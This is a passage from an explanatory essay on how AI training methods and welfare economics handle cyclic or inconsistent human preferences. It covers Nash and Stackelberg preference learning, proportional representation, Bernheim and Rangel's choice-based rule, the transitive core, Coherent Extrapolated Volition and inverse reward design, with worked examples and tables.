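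They also prove that the process and the penalised Nash game give almost the same policy when a reward model nearly fits the preferences. In both methods, the first round of training roughly reproduces the result of a reward model, and the second adds most of the effect of the cycle. The methods can differ much more when the cycle is strong.

Kim and colleagues want the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons aren't enough to calculate those shares, but they are enough to calculate upper limits on them, which are the 40, 20 and 35 per cent above. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit, so A gets 42 per cent, B 21 per cent and C 37 per cent. But with only one woman, there are no shares to represent, and the limits add up to 95 per cent, when upper limits on real shares would add up to at least 100.

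| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 27% | 18% | 55% |
| Nash learning, τ = 0.1 | 41% | 19% | 40% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stackelberg Follower, after A | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Markov chain, log odds | 40% | 26% | 34% |
| Population-proportional | 42% | 21% | 37% |

### Experiments with trained models

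Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of online posts, with Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge. Their best version beat a model trained with a reward model 60 per cent of the time. Another version, whose opponent was always the reference model, won 15 per cent of the time. They had not tuned the methods carefully and say the experiment was not meant to show that one is better.

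Pásztor and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on prompts from a set of 11,826 conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and four other qualities. They judged the results with a preference model based on those ratings. The Leader's answers won 61 per cent of comparisons against a model trained with a reward model, and tied with Nash learning at 50 per cent. The Follower did better, winning 66 per cent against the reward-trained model and 59 per cent against Nash learning. The Follower has an advantage because it sees a draft before it writes, but its results do show that a model can learn to improve on its own answers.

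In a larger test, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained using another language model's comparisons of its answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by GPT-4, rose from 9 per cent to 35 per cent for the Leader and 45 per cent for the Follower. Although the Follower had the higher win rate, its accuracy on a test of following exact instructions fell from 67 to 62 per cent, while the Leader's rose to 72 per cent.

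In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the game to more than two players. In one variant, the model competes against several of its earlier versions. They trained Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, for three rounds, then used GPT-5-mini as the judge. In the table, DPO is a common method that uses the Bradley-Terry formula without training a separate reward model, and INPO is an earlier Nash method.

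| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| Multiplayer Nash | 57.3% | 52.3% |

Wu and colleagues take these gains as evidence that the multiplayer game handles cycles and varied preferences better. The experiment gives little support for the claim about cycles, because a single reward model supplied all the preferences in this version, and comparisons based on one score per answer can't form a cycle. The gains must come from something else, perhaps steadier training from facing several opponents. Another version, in which each player had its own reward model, scored between 56.0 and 59.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, but Wu and colleagues cannot guarantee that such a game reaches an equilibrium.

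Kim and colleagues measured how much proportional representation lowers a method's win rate. They used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and compared each method's choices with films picked at random. Reward-model training beat the random films 78 per cent of the time, Nash learning 77 per cent and the proportional method 60 per cent. But the first two gave some films that people had ranked first no chance of being chosen, while the proportional method gave every film a probability of at least about half its share of first places.

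A method's win rate depends on its opponent, so a researcher who compares these methods by a single win rate favours one kind of solution. In the 80/65/60 example, always giving A wins 57 per cent of the time against a model that picks among the three answers at random, but only 40 per cent against a model that always gives C. The Nash mix wins exactly 50 per cent against both.

Wu and colleagues name OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as widely deployed systems built on the Bradley-Terry model, but they cite papers from 2022 and 2023, which cannot show how the companies train their current models. A team largely at Google DeepMind developed Nash learning, but a research paper from a company is not evidence that its products use the method. The experiments with Stackelberg learning and the multiplayer game used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they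 do not show how the companies train their current models either.

### Does a game avoid choosing a repair?

Nash learning produces a policy but keeps the cycle in the preference model, so strictly speaking it is not a repair. This is an advantage over a reward model, which hides the cycle. Developers who can see that a woman's comparisons form a cycle can ask her about it, or check whether she was thinking of something different each time.

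But the policy still determines what she gets. The methods in the first table of policies above start from the same three percentages, yet they produce policies that show her C never, about a third of the time or more than half the time. Developers who use a game have to choose a solution concept, a penalty and a reference model instead of one of six rankings.

Nash learning protects against the worst possible rival, which makes sense if the model will be compared with many unknown competitors. Koriyama and Liang call it more pessimistic than reward-based training and question whether that is always appropriate for a generative model. Nobody is trying to beat the model when the woman asks it a question. Kim and colleagues prefer proportionality, but prove that no method can both guarantee every answer a share in line with its first-place support and always give the overall winner when there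 is one. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, the first requirement means the model must sometimes give the minority's answer, which the second rules out.

The woman might have meta-preferences that narrow the choice, and a developer who followed them would not be imposing a standard on her. If she wants the same answer whenever she asks the same question, that rules out every mixed policy. If she insists that liking A more should never make the model give A less often, that rules out Nash learning without a penalty. But both meta-preferences allow the reward model, which always gives A, and the first also allows a policy that always gives C. A preference model trained only on her comparisons of answers doesn't contain these meta-preferences, so a developer who wants to follow them has to ask her about them separately.

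## Acting only where the rival repairs agree

An AI can sometimes avoid choosing among the possible repairs of a person's preferences by acting only on the rankings that all of them share. Suppose the academic with three contracts receives a fourth offer, D, a one-year post at $4,000 that she likes less than A, B or C. The three smallest repairs of her preferences are now A-B-C-D, B-C-A-D and C-A-B-D. Each ranks a different contract first, but all of them put D last, so an assistant could turn D down for her without choosing among the repairs.

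The three repairs agree about nothing else. Two of them rank A above B, two rank B above C and two rank C above A, but in each case the third reverses the order. Economists and AI researchers have therefore looked for other kinds of agreement that an assistant could act on.

### Agreement among choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, compare a person's choices instead of her possible rankings. Under their rule, published in its final form in 2009, x is better for her than y if she never chooses y when x is available. They think her choices should guide anyone who decides for her simply because the choices are hers, and they do not claim that the rule uncovers her true preferences.

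Suppose she makes these four choices.

| Options available | Her choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
| A, B and C | A |

She never takes B when A is available, or C when B is available, so the rule ranks A above B and B above C. But she takes C when only A and C are available, and A when all three are, so the rule leaves A and C unranked. An assistant choosing from all three would give her A, because nothing ranks above it. If only A and C were available, the rule would allow either, even though she takes C from that pair.

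Without the last row of the table, the rule would rank A above B, B above C and C above A, reproducing the cycle it started from. Her choice from the full set prevents this. She has to choose one option, and because the other two were available, neither can rank above it. In a cycle, every option has another ranked above it, so the ranking cannot be a cycle. The same argument works for longer cycles, which is why Bernheim and Rangel require her choices from every finite set of options and not just from pairs.

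Her choice from all three options also determines which comparison the rule drops. If she chose B, the rule would rank B above C and C above A but leave A and B unranked. This is more plausibly her own solution than a calculation from margins, since she chose with all the options available. But if she sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, the rule keeps only B over C, and if she chooses each of the three at some time, it ranks none of them.

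The result of Bernheim and Rangel's rule can also differ from anything a set of reconstructions could agree on. Reconstructions are transitive, so if every one put A above B and B above C, every one would also put A above C. Bernheim and Rangel's rule has no cycles but isn't transitive, so it can put A above B and B above C without putting A above C.

Part of the case for the rule is a proof that it never overrules a choice. If a person would choose an option from some list, the rule never ranks another option on that list as better for her. No other rule with this property ranks any pair that this one leaves unranked. Suppose another rule ranked x above y and this one did not. Then she must sometimes choose y when x is available, and the other rule would overrule that choice.

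However, the "never" requirement is so strict that the rule ranks nothing for the woman with the 80/65/60 preferences, who took each option in every pair at least sometimes. Bernheim and Rangel consider ignoring rare exceptions but see two problems. How rare an exception is depends on which situations one counts, and a person may choose best in a rare situation, for example because somebody has explained the options clearly.

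### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from a person's choices between pairs of options. He assumes that she has a complete and transitive ranking but that mistakes distort her choices, and he wants to recover as much of the ranking as he safely can. His method ranks x at least as high as y only if no third option conflicts with that ranking.

- If she finds z at least as good as x, she also finds z at least as good as y.
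- If she finds y at least as good as z, she also finds x at least as good as z.

In a strict three-way cycle, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her preference for A over B fails the first condition when z is C. Because she finds C at least as good as A, the condition requires her to find C at least as good as B, but she prefers B to C. The method therefore drops A over B. It drops the other two preferences for the same reason, leaving all three options unranked. The three smallest repairs also do not agree on the ranking of any pair.

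Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only method that meets six requirements. Two of them explain why it can't rank A, B and C when a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The first is that the names of the options must not matter. The second is that one option may rank at least as high as another only if the person finds it at least as good. If A is renamed B, B is renamed C and C is renamed A, the cycle stays the same, so a method that kept A over B would also have to keep B over C and C over A. Since the result must be transitive, B would then rank at least as high as A, which violates the second requirement because she prefers A to B.

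The other four requirements are more technical. The method must keep any preference that isn't part of a cycle, and its ranking must reverse if she reverses all her preferences. If the method keeps a ranking among many options, it must also keep it among fewer, and if it keeps a ranking in every group of three, it must keep it overall.

This caution can discard many preferences. In the earlier example, a person prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except that she prefers 0 to 101. Her only smallest repair reverses that one preference. The transitive core ranks the numbers from 1 to 100 in order but leaves 0 and 101 unranked against everything, which removes 201 of her 5,151 preferences.

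In other cases, the core ranks options that a person's choices don't rank directly. Suppose the drinker who dislikes sweet coffee notices a difference only when it exceeds 100 grains of sugar. A cup with no sugar and a cup with one grain taste the same to him. But he prefers the unsweetened cup to a cup with 101 grains, which tastes the same to him as the cup with one grain. The core therefore ranks the unsweetened cup above the cup with one grain, and by the same reasoning it puts all 1,000 cups in order. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave neighbouring cups unranked if he were willing to choose either.

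Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, extend the idea to gambles. They look for the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, satisfies the independence axiom and fits suitably with the rest. Their method treats independence as a requirement, but Allais rejected that axiom, so this part may be small for someone who chooses as he did.

### Where wishes cohere

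*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses agreement to guide a powerful AI acting for all of humanity. It begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he wants box B in the sense that matters for helping him. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. Under this proposal, the AI should act on what people would want "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

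Coherence in this sense depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. It should also be easier to block an action than to authorise one. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That chance probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may not justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake.

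Yudkowsky calls disagreement within one person "muddle". His example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't get one. Muddled wishes count for less, whether they support an action or oppose it. He distinguishes muddle from "spread", the uncertainty about what a person would come to want, and from "distance", how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to them now.

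The academic's cycle is a clear case of muddle, because whichever contract she received, she would prefer another. If muddle and spread together grow too large, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way instead of guessing.

But extrapolation removes many conflicts before any test of agreement. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred would reject it if his hatred faded. This is easy to defend because it follows Fred's own meta-preference. As in preference purification, though, the AI consults an improved Fred, and somebody has to write the procedure for improving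 him. Yudkowsky wants that procedure to respect people's wishes about how to extrapolate them, but an initial version has to exist first.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and one of its main problems is that human values may not converge. If they don't, an AI that follows the rule would do very little, though that would be safer than guessing.

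### Caution across reward functions

Machine learning has a more practical version of the idea. A designer usually gives a robot a reward function that worked well in training, and the robot follows it even in situations the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats that function only as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot works out how probable each possible true reward function is and avoids situations where the probable ones differ widely.

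Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on paths and lawns, with a penalty for crossing grass, and the robot later comes to a pond. The robot can infer the true reward function from the designer's choice by assuming, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, that designers tend to pick functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. There was no water in training, so a true reward function with a huge penalty for water fits the designer's choice as well as one with no penalty. Because the penalty might be huge, the robot should go round the pond.

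*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions maximising the worst-case reward and comparing each situation with a baseline as ways to be cautious. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead maximises the average reward across the candidates, which amounts to planning with a single, averaged reward function.

These methods do more than act where the repairs agree, as the earlier careers example shows. The woman in that example thinks it reasonable to give pay a weight of either 40 or 60 per cent.

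| Career | Utility with 40% on pay | Utility with 60% on pay | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Music | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Teaching | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The two sets of weights agree about none of these comparisons. Yet a planner that maximises the worst case sends her to teach, and one that maximises the average sends her to law or music. A planner that moves her only if the worst case improves on a baseline leaves her where she started. None of her options is a disaster, unlike near a pond, where pessimism may be wise. Teaching is second best by both of her standards, and she never asked for a career like that.

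Inverse reward design also assumes that a true reward function exists and that the designer implicitly knows it. The robot is uncertain about a fact, so it can reduce its uncertainty by asking the designer. If a person's preference cycle is stable, there may be no such fact, and her answers about which candidate function is hers could repeat the cycle. Wang's proposed ensemble for hard choices avoids this assumption because its agent treats disagreement among reward models as a hard choice rather than as ignorance.

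### Birds, dollars and careers

The possible reconstructions in the bird study differ on how much a bird is worth, and even on whether the number of birds matters, but none of them makes it worse to save more birds. If two projects cost the same, an assistant can therefore choose the one that saves more. This requires a slightly weaker form of agreement, in which at least one reconstruction ranks that project higher and none ranks it lower, because someone who pays only to take part is indifferent between the two.

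The reconstructions also all support paying 88 cents to save 2,000 birds, or about $80 to save 200,000. They disagree about paying more than that, so the assistant would have to ask her before spending more.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves $100 on one day and $110 on the next unranked if both of the woman's conflicting choices count. If the record started on the day of the $100, it would omit her earlier plan to wait, and the rule would rank the $100 higher.

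Raising the later sum helps surprisingly little. Bernheim and Rangel's theorem about present bias covers every series of offers she could face and assumes that she predicts her own later choices. With her present bias of 0.8, the theorem implies that, from today's standpoint, a payment on day 31 ranks above $100 on day 30 only if it exceeds about $80,800.

To see why, suppose the later payment is $80,000. On day 30 she would take slightly more than $64,000 at once instead of waiting one more day. Knowing this on day 29, she would take slightly more than $51,200 then, and so on back to about $99 tomorrow. If someone arranged such a series of offers, she would foresee ending up with about $99 tomorrow instead of the $80,000, so today she would lock in the $100 on day 30. She would have chosen $100 when $80,000 was available, and one such choice is enough to leave the two sums unranked.

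Hardly anyone will ever get these offers, and an assistant that refused to recommend $80,000 over $100 would be absurd. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that when the periods are as short as a day, their rule may be useful only for short-term problems such as procrastination, not retirement.

Law and music also stay unranked if the woman is willing to take either. An assistant has to know this about her, because a short record of her choices can mislead it. If she has faced the choice once and joined the law firm, she has never chosen music when law was available, so applying the rule mechanically would rank law above music even though her pick was arbitrary. Acting only where her utility functions agree avoids this error and still lets the assistant accept a raise for her within either career.

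### No answer where people need one

An agreement rule is most informative when a person's preferences are already nearly coherent, and she may not need much help then. Bernheim and Rangel concede that their rule can rank very little when her preferences conflict badly. They reply that it approaches the standard method as the inconsistencies shrink, so economists can adopt it before they know how serious the inconsistencies are. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim adds that useful theories of behaviour generally reveal much coherence beneath the anomalies. If a woman wavers between two similar jobs but always refuses a dangerous one, the rule still ranks the dangerous one below the other two.

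That reply doesn't resolve the hard cases. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti argued in 2014 for starting from a model of how people decide. Suppose a diner chooses fish over pasta from a menu with only those two dishes, but orders pasta from a menu of thirty dishes that lists fish on the last page. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves fish and pasta unranked. An economist who assumes that the diner read only the first page can infer that she prefers fish. But she may have read the whole menu and doubted that a kitchen with thirty dishes serves fresh fish. Economists can rank more options with a model because it adds an assumption about the diner, but the rankings are only as reliable as that assumption.

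Doing nothing is also a choice, as the law firm's deadline showed. The cafeteria director cannot even wait, because the food has to go somewhere. Bernheim and Rangel's framework doesn't help her, because it always treats the effect of changing only the presentation as ambiguous. Yudkowsky's preference for "no" over "yes" has a similar effect, because it favours whatever already exists.

The best response is to return the decision to the person, which is easy if they are awake and have time. An assistant can tell the woman when the law firm's offer expires and ask what it should do if she hasn't answered by then, so that she chooses the default. When the person can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient, the assistant still has to do something, and agreement among the repairs can only narrow the options. It should then be clear that the choice among the remaining options rests on a default,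 a coin toss or a doctor's judgment, not on the patient's preference.

### Which reconstructions count

An agreement rule also needs a list of the repairs that have to agree. For the woman with the 80/65/60 preferences, counting overridden choices gave the ranking A-B-C and HodgeRank gave A-C-B, so both put A first. Two more rankings, C-A-B and B-C-A, reverse only one of her majority preferences, as A-B-C does. If the list includes them too, the four rankings don't all agree on the order of any two options.

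| Rankings on the list | What they all agree on |
|---|---|
| A-B-C and A-C-B | A is above both B and C |
| Those two and C-A-B | A is above B |
| Those three and B-C-A | Nothing |

A designer can shorten the list of rankings to get the AI to act, or lengthen it to hold the AI back. Calling the rankings "reasonable" does not help unless the woman has a view about what makes a ranking reasonable.

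Bernheim and Rangel must likewise decide which choices to count. Leaving some out can increase the number of pairs their rule ranks but never reduce it. For instance, they consider leaving out decisions made in stages and keeping those made all at once. If a person can spread her spending over her lifetime as she likes, the rule then recommends exactly what she would plan at the first moment. It gives that answer because the staged decisions are excluded, though nobody has shown that she misunderstood them.

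They also have to separate the features of an option from the conditions in which she chooses it. They count something as a condition if it would change when someone else chose for her. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. "Chosen by her on the thirtieth day" stops being true when a planner chooses, so the time of choice is a condition. By this test, the wording of the disease problem is also a condition, which rules out the repair that treated the wording as relevant. The test is sensible, but some people care about having chosen for themselves, and the test doesn't count that as a feature of their options. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other economists may draw the line elsewhere, and say their framework at least shows where the disagreement lies.

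A long list can still be useful, particularly for rejecting bad options. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) study how to divide goods among people when an economist knows only their past choices. A division is efficient if no other would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. They derive an incomplete ranking from the choices and an assumption about how people value mixtures. They show that a division is efficient by this ranking exactly when it is efficient under at least one set of utilities consistent with the choices. A division that fails this test is inefficient whichever of those utilities are correct, so an adviser can reject it without deciding among them.

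### Mistakes again

Choices that agree can also be mistaken. Someone who always overlooks the fees on a bank account may choose an expensive account every time, and the rule would rank it above a cheaper one. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant took a different approach in 2012. As Nishimura describes it, they look for a hidden welfare ranking that underlies the rankings a person's behaviour reveals under different frames. If such a ranking exists, unanimous choices might not reflect it, because the same distortion could affect them all.

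Bernheim and Rangel would exclude the bank customer's choices because she misunderstood her options. This brings back the main problem with preference purification, but they try to define mistakes narrowly. A choice counts as a mistake only if she misperceived what was available and her choices in clearer conditions contradict it.

Their examples are persuasive. Suppose someone chooses x when he hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or he is blind, his choice of x is the better guide to what he wants. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left for traffic, and nobody thinks they want to be hit. In both cases, we can tell what went wrong from evidence about eyesight or attention, without a theory of what the person ought to want.

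The boundary is less clear in other cases, because Bernheim and Rangel also allow a choice to be excluded when the person wrongly forecast its consequences or failed to pay attention. In the disease problem, a reader who thinks only of the 200 survivors overlooks part of the outcome, as does one who thinks only of the 400 deaths. An ingenious economist could therefore exclude either choice and keep the one he preferred.

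Bernheim and Rangel suggest setting aside choices that may be mistakes, then checking whether the conclusion changes when they are put back. This check is useful for an AI. If the same option comes out best either way, the AI does not need to settle which choices were mistakes. If the best option changes, the recommendation depends on that judgment, and the AI can show this to the person.

Bernheim and Rangel object to letting her settle the matter by choosing which of her choices should count. They argue that this is just one more choice, and that giving it authority over the others is arbitrary. In the case of the $100, she would also have to make it in advance, so it would favour the planner just as opening a locked savings account does. The objection is strong when her views about her choices change with her situation, but weaker when they stay the same. If she says, both in advance and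 with the $100 in her hand, that she wants help to wait, an assistant that helps her is following a view she holds throughout, so it doesn't have to judge between two sides.
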